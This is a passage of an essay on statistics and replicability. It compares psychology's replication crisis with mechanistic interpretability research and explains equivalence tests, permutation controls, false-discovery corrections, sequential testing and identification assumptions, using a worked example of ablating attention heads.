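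| Source | Significant again, in the same direction | Typical original effect | Typical effect on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 35 of 97 findings (36%) | Mean *r* of 0.403 (d of about 0.88) | Mean *r* of 0.197 (d of about 0.40) |
| *Many Labs 2* | 15 of 28 findings (54%) | Median d of 0.60 | Median d of 0.15 |
| Tyner and colleagues | 49% of papers, 55% of claims | Median *r* of 0.25 (d of about 0.52) | Median *r* of 0.10 (d of about 0.20) |

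Two of the projects used the correlation *r* as their effect size. The values of d in brackets come from the standard conversion for two equal groups, d = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), and are only approximate for other designs.

The average original effect in the 2015 project would have passed a cutoff of 0.8, but when the studies were repeated, the average effect was less than half as large. In *Many Labs 2*, nine of the 28 effects went in the opposite direction to the original.

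A large original effect was some evidence that a finding would replicate. In the 2015 project, the correlation between the size of the original effect and successful replication was 0.30, close to the 0.33 correlation between a small original p-value and success. But larger original effects also shrank more, as the winner's curse predicts. The experience and expertise of the research teams made little difference.

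Because Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results in the 2026 project, effect sizes would have shrunk somewhat even if every original researcher had done everything right.

### Why the effects shrank

One cause is small samples. According to Bogdan's article for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, the median study in social psychology had only 80 to 100 participants for much of 2004 to 2014. With 45 people in each of two groups, a study has less than a 50% chance of detecting a true d of 0.4, which is low enough for the winner's curse to be a problem. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) describe a common belief that made this worse, namely that an effect that is significant in a small sample is bound to remain significant in a larger one.

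The 2015 project also offers indirect evidence about samples and design. Only 25% of the social psychology findings held up, compared with 50% in cognitive psychology, the study of processes such as memory and attention. The Open Science Collaboration suggests that this is partly because the original social psychology studies reported weaker effects. Cognitive psychologists also more often test the same person in both conditions, which increases statistical power just as running the same prompts with and without a component does.

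Researchers and journals also published mostly significant results. Tyner and colleagues extracted every outcome they could identify from 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were significant. Even if every hypothesis in those papers were true, studies with 50% power would produce significant results about half the time. Many nonsignificant results must therefore have gone unreported, unless the studies had much more power than psychology's sample sizes suggest.

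Flexible analysis is the third cause. In a companion study published in *Nature*, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. The Center for Open Science reported the results in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect within 0.05 of the original d, and 57% came within 0.20. Analysts reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no effect or an unclear one 24% of the time, and found the opposite 2% of the time. A researcher who tried several reasonable analyses could therefore often have found one that supported the claim and one that didn't, though this doesn't prove that the original researchers chose their analyses to get a result.

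Finally, researchers treated a result just past the cutoff as if it were established. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled 103 findings from four replication projects, including the 2015 project and *Many Labs 2*. Many papers report only that p was below some value, so Gordon's team sorted the findings into two groups. About 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value. Bogdan cites this result as a reason to distrust p-values between 0.005 and 0.05.

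The original estimates in this group must often have been much too high, because bad luck in the repetitions can't explain a rate as low as 28%. If a study finds an effect with p = 0.04 and its estimate is exactly right, a second study of the same size would reach p < 0.05 about 54% of the time. Most of the repetitions were larger than the originals, so they should have succeeded even more often.

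Gordon and colleagues also studied whether researchers could predict which findings would replicate. Researchers traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, and the final prices predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Predicting replication only for findings with p at or below 0.005 would have been about as accurate.

At a cutoff of d = 0.8 with five runs per group, a result that just meets the cutoff has a p-value of 0.24, which is much weaker evidence than the findings that replicated 28% of the time. A d of 0.8 needs about 27 runs per group to reach p = 0.005. The 74% and 28% rates don't apply to interpretability, because they also depend on how many of the psychologists' hypotheses were true and how the psychologists selected their results.

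### Preregistration and larger samples

Psychologists responded mainly by preregistering their studies and testing more people. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Readers can then tell planned tests from patterns the researchers noticed afterwards. Medical researchers adopted preregistration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials that opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

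A Registered Report adds peer review at this stage. Reviewers assess the design and planned analysis, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the reward for getting a significant result.

Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Preregistration would produce this pattern if it reduced selective reporting. But researchers who preregister may also study different questions or be more careful in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from preregistration.

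Preregistration also has limits. Bogdan notes that some registered plans never become public. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, add that a plan helps only if it is detailed and researchers follow it strictly. They also describe a bias that remains even when every study has a single planned analysis. Reasonable designs produce effects of different sizes, and the designs that produce larger effects are more likely to reach significance and get reported.

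There is clearer evidence that samples have grown. In social psychology, the median sample has risen to about 250 people. A study of that size with two equal groups has a nearly 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.4, but only about a 35% chance of detecting a d of 0.2. Samples in other areas of psychology are 50% to 100% larger than they were a decade ago.

Bogdan's *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025) looked for the effects of these changes in 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024. For each article, Bogdan calculated the share of significant results that narrowly passed, with p between 0.01 and 0.05. The expected share is 80% if no effect exists, but only about 26% if an effect exists and the study has 80% power. The share fell in every area of psychology.

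Stronger p-values suggest that more of the newer findings would hold up, but nobody has tested this directly on a large scale. Neither the 2015 project nor Tyner and colleagues covered papers published after 2018, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication success by publication year. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the 2026 replications, says only that later reforms might have improved matters.

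### Objections to the replication projects

One objection is that a repetition may fail because the conditions changed. No two psychology experiments are identical, and it isn't always clear what a repetition should keep the same. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A researcher who repeats it today could use Obama again, the current US president, or the leader of the participants' own country.

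*Many Labs 2* provides good evidence that changed conditions were not the main reason findings failed to replicate, at least for the 28 it tested. An effect that disappeared on average because it depended on the setting should have been strong in some samples and absent in others. But the effects that varied significantly between samples were mostly the largest ones, and only one effect with an average near zero varied significantly. Results also differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between samples from Western, industrialised countries and samples from elsewhere.

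In the 2015 project, the original effect was larger than the replicated one in 82 of 99 comparisons. If random changes in conditions were the only cause, effects should have grown about as often as they shrank. The original researchers might have adjusted their experiments until they found conditions in which the effect was strong, but an effect that appears only under such conditions is less general than most readers would assume.

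Some of the failures were probably false negatives. Holzmeister and colleagues consider the 2015 project underpowered because its contributors chose sample sizes that would detect the original effects, which were inflated. On average, the project's repetitions had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. A repetition with that chance has only about a 39% chance of detecting an effect half as large. The project's 36% success rate therefore probably underestimates how many of the effects were real. Holzmeister and colleagues put the success rate across all the large projects at about 50%.

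Another objection is that whether a finding "replicated" also depends on a cutoff, usually p < 0.05 in the original direction. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from combining the original and new data, which favours success because the original result was always positive. Definitions that required the new effect to match the original closely gave some of the lowest rates, but they also count a much larger effect as a failure.

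Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, argue that yes-or-no replication verdicts can't establish whether there was a crisis. Suppose 100 laboratories each repeat a finding once, under slightly different conditions, and 50 succeed. Every laboratory may have had an even chance of success, or the effect may always appear under half of the conditions and never under the others. One verdict per laboratory isn't enough to tell these two cases apart.

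This is a good argument against reading much into a single success rate. Buzbas and Devezer also claim that researchers couldn't reliably tell a finding with a true success rate of 80% from one with a rate of 20%, even with an impractically large number of repetitions. That seems too strong, because it holds in a simplified model where all the repetitions share one randomly chosen set of conditions, which they acknowledge is not how replication projects work. In their more realistic model, each repetition has its own conditions, and the estimate of the average rate becomes more precise with more repetitions. Their argument also doesn't apply to the drop in effect sizes, which researchers can measure without judging whether each repetition succeeded.

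The last objection is that the problem was real but limited to a small part of psychology. Astral Codex Ten's *Psychology Research Is Mostly Fine* places it mainly in social psychology, especially in research on social priming, which studies how trivial cues might have large effects on behaviour. Asterisk's *Rebuilding After the Replication Crisis* describes a typical example from 2012, in which students supposedly became more creative when they sat next to a box because it reminded them of "thinking outside the box". Astral Codex Ten estimates that at most 0.2% of psychologists study social priming, and points out that little of an introductory textbook depends on it.

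The gap between social and cognitive psychology in the 2015 project partly supports this view. But half of the cognitive findings also failed to replicate, and in the 2026 project psychology's success rate (49%) was similar to those of business, political science and sociology. The two sides may be describing different research. Textbooks mostly contain ideas that many researchers have tested over decades, while the replication projects sampled individual papers, most of which never reach a textbook.

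### Cheap data, exact copies and precise interventions

Nobody seems to have repeated a representative sample of published interpretability findings, so the field has no replication rate to compare with psychology's. Researchers can still check whether the causes of psychology's problems are present in interpretability.

The most obvious difference between psychology and interpretability is how long it takes to collect data. Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that if an original result only just reached p < 0.05, a repetition needs about ten times as many participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large. Collecting that much data could take a psychologist months. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took under four minutes, so running it on ten times as many prompts would probably take less than an hour.

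Bogdan concludes that interpretability researchers have little reason to manipulate their analyses until p falls below 0.05. A researcher whose p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05 can collect more data and aim for p < 0.001. This is good advice when each data point is a prompt, but it is much harder to follow when each one is a separately trained model. A study with three trained models has too small a sample, like a psychology study with too few people.

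Vaccaro draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Vaccaro studies behavioural experiments that give AI agents the kinds of task psychologists give people. When another version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, a researcher can try hundreds and report one. Expense limits how many versions researchers can try with human participants.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question and other choices, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed anchoring and presented them as evidence that the effect is general.

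Bogdan and Vaccaro are both right, because they are concerned with different sources of error. More prompts reduce the error that comes from having a small sample. They do nothing about a researcher's freedom to choose among experiments that give different answers. If one way of ablating a head gives a d of 2 and another gives a d of 0.1, a researcher who reports only the first can repeat it on 10,000 fresh prompts and get a d of 2 every time. Larger samples would have solved much of psychology's problem, but interpretability researchers also need to commit to an analysis in advance or report all the ones they tried. (Some already preregister their predictions.)

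Interpretability's second advantage is that its experiments can be repeated exactly. Buzbas and Devezer define an exact repetition as one that differs from the original only in its randomly drawn sample, and say that psychologists rarely achieve this. An interpretability researcher can do it easily by running the same code on the same model with new prompts. If the effect disappears, a change in the participants or the culture can't be the explanation. The researcher can also repeat the experiment many times under each of several conditions to measure how the results vary between conditions, which a single verdict from each laboratory doesn't show.

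This works only if researchers share what they used. When the 2026 project tried to recalculate published results from the original data, the data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, checkers who had both the data and the code got about the same result for 91% of papers, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the paper on this project, also reports better reproducibility in journals that require authors to share data. Models available only through a company's website pose a similar problem, because the company may change a model without renaming it.

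An exact repetition also repeats the original's mistakes. Anyone who reran the misplaced ablation code that Huang found would have got the same wrong ranking of heads. The Open Science Collaboration warns that if a finding has an alternative explanation, that explanation may also account for a successful repetition. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore want more conceptual replications, in which researchers test the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis. Interpretability probably needs these even more than psychology does, because direct repetition is so easy that passing it proves less. A second team could, for example, write its own ablation code or replace a head's output with an average instead of zero.

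Precise interventions also don't ensure that a measurement captures the intended concept. A psychologist who asks people to think about old age can't be sure what they think about, and measures their behaviour with a lot of noise. An interpretability researcher can set one head's output to exactly zero and read the change in log-probability directly, which removes most of the measurement error that weakened psychology experiments. But the researcher may still be wrong about what the head represents, or may have pushed the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Hullman and colleagues report that critics of machine learning worry less about random noise in measurements than about whether a measurement captures the intended concept.

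### Thousands of components and a handful of models

In other respects interpretability is worse off than psychology. Psychologists usually test a few hypotheses that they have some reason to believe, while interpretability researchers often screen every component in a model. Such a search can find effects where none exist, as the dead-salmon experiment showed in neuroscience. Holzmeister and colleagues list unlikely hypotheses among the main reasons findings fail to replicate. When few of the tested hypotheses are true, false positives make up a larger share of the significant results.

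Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 sparse autoencoder features, of which 100 affect some behaviour, using a test with 80% power and a cutoff of p < 0.05. About 80 of those 100 will pass, along with about 495 of the other 9,900, so only 14% of the features that pass affect the behaviour. If half of the 10,000 features affected it, the figure would be 94%.

If interpretability researchers use fresh prompts to retest the features that passed the first test, about 64 real features and 25 false ones will remain. A third round will leave about 51 real features and one false one. Few psychologists could run three rounds of a large experiment before publishing. In interpretability, retesting on new data is easy enough to be routine, although each round also loses some of the real features.

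Interpretability researchers may also have more freedom than psychologists to choose an analysis. The reanalyses in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* split 74%, 24% and 2% among three conclusions. If those percentages held for every study, two randomly chosen analysts would disagree about 39% of the time, and less often if some studies were easier to agree on than others. In Mahale's study of circuits in GPT-2 small, two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73.2% of the time. The comparison is rough, because Mahale's analyses could reach more than three conclusions and included combinations that few researchers would use, but it gives no reason to think that precise interventions make the choice of analysis matter less.

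A finding may also hold for only one model. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers in psychology and machine learning imply that their claims apply well beyond what they studied, without saying how far. Psychologists drew conclusions about people in general from university students in rich Western countries, and interpretability researchers often draw conclusions about language models from GPT-2 small or a few other open models.

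This problem may be more serious in interpretability. An experiment on one trained model resembles a psychology experiment on one person, with prompts in place of trials. A psychologist who gave one person 10,000 memory tests would learn a lot about that person's memory, but would have to test other people to learn whether it was typical. *Many Labs 2* repeated the same experiments on many groups of people and found that the results depended more on which effect was tested than on which group was tested. Interpretability researchers can't assume the same of models. The heads Huang selected passed the specificity test in DistilGPT2 but not in GPT-2 small, and the direction Aamir and Bin Adil studied had a detectable effect in Qwen-7B but not in Llama-8B.

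Researchers could copy the design of *Many Labs 2* by choosing a varied set of models in advance, running the same intervention on all of them, and reporting every result. Unless they choose the models in advance, agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems, as Vaccaro's anchoring example shows. On the preregistration form that Vaccaro proposes, researchers therefore state which models they tried during development and how many versions of the prompt they tested before choosing one.

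## Other rules for deciding what is causal

A fixed cutoff is simple to apply, and readers can compare studies that use the same one. Researchers who commit to it in advance also can't move it after seeing their results. The alternatives require more decisions, such as how small an effect can be before it stops mattering or which components to use as controls. Researchers could make each of these decisions to favor their preferred result, so committing to the rules in advance is even more important than it is with a cutoff.

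The differences are easiest to see when several rules are applied to the same data. Suppose a researcher uses one set of prompts to choose ten attention heads in a single trained model. The researcher then ablates each head on 20 fresh prompts and records the drop in the right answer's log-probability, in nats:

| Head | Mean drop | Standard deviation | Paired d | Passes a cutoff of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
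| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.70 | No |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.18 | No |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.07 | No |
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.17 | No |

### A smallest effect of interest

A researcher can start by choosing the smallest effect that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends making this choice before seeing the data and justifying it on practical grounds. For example, the researcher might choose 0.1 nats, which changes the right answer's probability by about 10%.

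An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. If Δ̂ is the measured effect, δ the smallest effect of interest and *SE* the standard error, the researcher calculates

$$T_- = \frac{\hat{\Delta} + \delta}{SE}, \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat{\Delta} - \delta}{SE}$$

The test classifies an effect as negligible if *T*₋ is high enough to rule out values of −δ or lower and *T*₊ is low enough to rule out values of δ or higher. With 20 paired runs and a 5% error rate, *T*₋ must be above 1.73 and *T*₊ must be below −1.73. For head 9, *T*₋ is 3.3 and *T*₊ is −2.7, so the test classifies its effect as negligible.

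*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a simpler way to get the same answer, using the 90% confidence interval (90% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate). If the whole interval lies between −δ and δ, the effect is too small to matter. If the whole interval is above δ, the effect is large enough to matter. Otherwise the data can't settle the question.

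Heads 2, 9 and 10 have negligible effects by this test, and heads 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have effects that matter. The test is inconclusive for heads 7 and 8. Heads 8 and 9 fall on the same side of the cutoff, but head 9 has almost no effect on prompts like these, while head 8 could lower the log-probability by as much as 0.25 nats. If head 8 has no effect, the researcher would need about 175 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that its effect is negligible.

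Head 2 passed the cutoff with a d of 1.0 because its tiny effect hardly varies between prompts. The equivalence test shows that the effect is negligible only if the smallest effect of interest is set in nats. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) treats equivalence in raw units and equivalence in standard deviations as separate goals, and a head can meet one without the other.

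The main weakness of an equivalence test is that someone has to choose δ. Simonsohn (2015), in *Accepting the Null*, compares several ways to choose it for replication studies. Simonsohn prefers the smallest effect that the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting, but concedes that this is a matter of taste. For an original study with five runs per group, a d of about 1.1 gives a one-in-three chance of detection. A follow-up could therefore "accept the null" even though a d of 1.0 remained possible. That result would be a fair criticism of the original study, but it wouldn't show that the component does nothing.

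Another approach is to report the smallest δ that the data support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with over 11,000 paired trials, even trivial effects would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such bounds, but warns that they only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. It treats one of its bounds, 0.427 standard deviations, as inconclusive. This seems the right way to read them, since any experiment, however small, supports some value of δ.

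The result of an equivalence test also depends on the unit of analysis. Nadaf fixed a band of ±0.4 standard deviations in advance, and the resulting interval, −0.334 to 0.139, lies inside it. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was 0.335. But the 195 measurements came from only 75 prompts, and Nadaf acknowledges that the result is less secure when prompts are the unit. If each prompt counted once, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.54, which is outside the band.

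*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) has a more extreme version of this problem. It tested equivalence within five percentage points using three runs that differed only because of server randomness. In another comparison, runs of this kind gave a d above 30. The paper recommends testing on its 5,000 individual problems as a stronger design, which would need no more model runs.

### Comparing a head with its controls

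An effect that matters may still be no larger than the effect of damaging any similar component, which is why researchers need matched controls. A permutation test turns the comparison into a p-value. Suppose the model has 40 heads in each layer, so the five layers nearest to a candidate contain 199 other heads. The researcher ablates them all on the same prompts. If the candidate were no different from the others, its drop would be equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The p-value is

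$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with a drop at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

None of head 1's 199 controls has a drop as large as head 1's, so its p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. Head 3 is in an early layer, where removing almost any head does damage. Of its 199 controls, 45 have drops at least as large, so its p-value is 46/200, or 0.23. Head 3's effect is well above the smallest effect of interest, but nothing suggests that it is unusual among its controls.

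This test doesn't require the effects to follow a bell curve or the researcher to choose a standard deviation to divide by, but it needs enough controls to reach a low p-value. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so comparing one head with the other 11 can't give a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. Huang instead used 1,000 random sets of heads, which allowed a p-value as low as 1/1,001.

A permutation test can't detect a procedural mistake that favours the selected components. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) ran 2,000 permutations for each of its claims about shared information. However, an earlier, leaky version of its pipeline produced significant results where there should have been none. The experimenters now interpret a result only if control models that should show no effect fall within two standard deviations of zero.

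### Correcting for many heads

Testing ten heads gives the researcher ten chances of a false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. To keep that share at or below 5%, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/10, the second with 0.05 × 2/10, and so on. The researcher then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold and accepts that head and every head ranked before it.

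The three smallest p-values here are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.010, with thresholds of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. The fourth is 0.030, above its threshold of 0.020, and no later p-value meets its threshold either. Three heads therefore pass:

| Head | 90% interval (nats) | Size of effect | Controls with a drop at least as large | p-value | Passes after correction | Passed the d cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
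| 1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | Matters | 0 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Negligible | 90 | 0.455 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.21 to 0.51 | Matters | 45 | 0.230 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.13 to 0.35 | Matters | 5 | 0.030 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.13 to 0.43 | Matters | 1 | 0.010 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.16 to 0.74 | Matters | 0 | 0.005 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 0.01 to 0.39 | Unclear | 7 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 8 | −0.09 to 0.25 | Unclear | 60 | 0.305 | No | No |
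| 9 | −0.05 to 0.07 | Negligible | 110 | 0.555 | No | No |
| 10 | −0.07 to 0.03 | Negligible | 150 | 0.755 | No | No |

The d cutoff selects heads 1 to 4, while the three rules together select heads 1, 5 and 6. The cutoff misses head 6, which has the second-largest drop, because that head's effect varies a lot between prompts. Head 4 may well be special too, and more prompts or controls might show this.

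The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It limits the chance of even one false positive by requiring each p-value to be at most 0.05/10, so head 5 would fail. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for choosing components to investigate further, while Bonferroni suits a final claim where a single false positive would be a serious problem.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a method that limits the average share of false positives among selected features over many repeated analyses. The share in any single analysis can be higher, but researchers sometimes overstate the guarantee. The paper, for example, suggests reporting that at most 10% of its 129 selected features are false positives.

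Correcting for multiple tests also can't remove effects that are real but irrelevant. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured 1,600 attention heads at points where the model was not making the decision under study, so a sound measure of importance should have selected almost none of them. Even after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 309 heads had significant positive effects and 282 had significant negative ones, probably because some heads make the model's answers more or less confident regardless of the decision. The researchers solved this by subtracting each head's effect at these neutral points from its effect at real decisions.

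### Pooling estimates across heads

The rules so far estimate each head's effect separately. A multilevel model estimates all the effects together and pulls the noisiest ones towards the average, which counteracts the winner's curse. In its simplest form,

$$\text{pooled estimate} = w\,y + (1 - w)\,\bar{y}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here *y* is the head's measured drop, *ȳ* is the average over all heads, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects, estimated from the data. In the invented data, the average is about 0.2 nats and *τ* is about 0.16. Head 6 has a standard error of 0.17, so its estimate falls from 0.45 to about 0.32. Head 1's standard error is only 0.09, so its estimate falls less, from 0.50 to 0.43.

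Pooling gives better estimates on average, but it assumes that the true effects roughly follow a bell curve. In many models, most heads probably do almost nothing for a given task and a few do a lot. Suppose that five of 144 heads have a true effect of 0.4 nats, the others have none, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The simple formula would shrink the estimates for the five important heads to about 0.15 on average. A statistical model that allows for a few large effects would avoid most of this error. Pooling also doesn't determine which heads count as causal, so the researcher still needs to set a smallest effect of interest.

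### Early tests for circuits

Interpretability researchers have also developed their own statistical methods. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt with three strict tests for circuits:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
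- *Minimality:* removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

Of the six published circuits given these tests, the two that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three. A circuit for copying repeated text passed two, and one for completing Python documentation passed one. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for the task with two names and the task with years, passed none. About half the connections in the years circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful to the model.

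The equivalence test assumes that the circuit and the model are equivalent unless the data show otherwise, so a researcher can get a bad circuit to pass by testing it on very few prompts. The independence test has the same serious flaw. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss real differences, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

Shi and colleagues also compared circuits with random ones, which is an easier standard. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when they replaced the removed activity with activity from altered prompts, removing all of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing either of its two circuits. Because this result is so strange, they advise against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it.

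*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) finds no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable, and encourages statisticians to help.

### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop when the results seem convincing, which increases false positives under a fixed cutoff. Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity, published at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, to allow this kind of early stopping. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The method then updates a confidence interval for the average score after every test. There is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time.

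The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible value *m* of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below *m*. After *n* tests, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

where *Yₜ* is the score on test *t* and *λₜ* is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before that score is known. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method discards every value at which the gambler does reach $20, and the remaining values form the interval.

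Suppose a circuit scores a perfect 1 on every test and the researcher wants to show that its true average is at least 0.90. Asiaee limits *λ* to 0.5, so the gambler betting against 0.90 gains at most 5% on each test and needs 62 tests to reach $20. In Asiaee's experiments, a perfect copy of a network needed 64 tests.

Asiaee used the betting method on circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour that returned after patching in the circuit's normal activity. For the full 13-head circuit, 102 prompts were enough to show a score of at least 0.90. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, an older formula that ignores how much the scores vary, required 1,875. Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of tests 10- to 30-fold.

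But that saving is relative to a very cautious method. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped the same internal values between images in the original and simplified networks to check whether they agreed. For a version that agreed 98.4% of the time, showing agreement of at least 95% took 342 tests with betting and 9,849 with the Hoeffding intervals. A conventional interval calculated once, after 200 tests, would show this about 60% of the time. Continuous checking therefore seems to require a moderate number of extra tests, which is worthwhile for being able to stop early.

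Asiaee checked the guarantee by looking at results after every ten tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time. In a matched comparison, the median number of tests was lower with ordinary random sampling than with an option that concentrates tests on likely failures, whether the goal was to confirm high agreement or to rule it out.

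The guarantee covers only the interventions the researcher specified. One simplified version of the digit network matched the original 99.0% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Researchers still have to decide whether 0.90 is high enough, and those who test many components also need to correct for multiple comparisons.

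### Predicting before intervening

Bugaud presented a broader procedure, Predict–Intervene–Validate, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researcher first derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers a threshold for success, and tests the prediction on models not used to develop it. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism at several strengths and with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

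In Bugaud's study of small recurrent networks, the prediction for one mechanism had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new models, and 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct at the registered threshold. Intervening on the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, so the intervention probably fails less than 1% of the time. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

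The procedure's best feature is that claims can fail it, and 13 of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses did. Researchers with only one copy of a large language model could follow the same three stages using new prompts, but their claims would then apply only to that model.

Researchers can also plan what to do when a prediction fails. In *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, the experimenters had committed to suspending a failed claim, running a fixed set of diagnostic checks, and setting new thresholds before collecting data for any revised claim. They had to do this once. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes also registering the number of tests, because a small pilot study can predict how many tests a claim about mechanism will need.

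### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Suppose a researcher patches a direction in a model's activity and the output changes as expected on a million prompts. The normal computation may use that direction, or the patch may have switched on a pathway that is usually dormant. Either would produce the same result, so testing more prompts can't show which is true. Statisticians call this a problem of identification rather than estimation. Asiaee says that Certified Interventional Fidelity solves only the estimation problem.

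Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state their assumptions when they infer a mechanism from a measured effect. Researchers who use activation patching assume, for example, that the patch doesn't activate parallel pathways. Those who use sparse autoencoders often assume that the features are the model's own units, rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activity.

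In an audit of ten well-known papers, none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four not at all. Five treated a measure such as an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partially. The auditors chose the papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

A follow-up with 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details. They would usually have missed a section in the main text. The two coders also agreed only slightly better than chance about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26.

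Lin and Liu want any paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. They want the main text to list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong. They discuss the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science, and reply that papers that take this view can avoid causal language. They also address the worry that authors would state their assumptions in boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should look for assumptions that evidence could contradict.

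Interpretability researchers could also reply that they need fewer assumptions than economists, whose disclosure practices Lin and Liu want the field to adopt. Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, so they need hardly any assumptions to claim that the ablation changed the output. An economist can't observe the same person with and without a job-training course. This is a good reply for the weakest kind of causal claim, but not for claims that a component carries out a specific computation, where the objection is strongest.

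### Reviewing claims and rerunning code

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for the field to develop shared guidelines for checking such claims. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them hard to compare.

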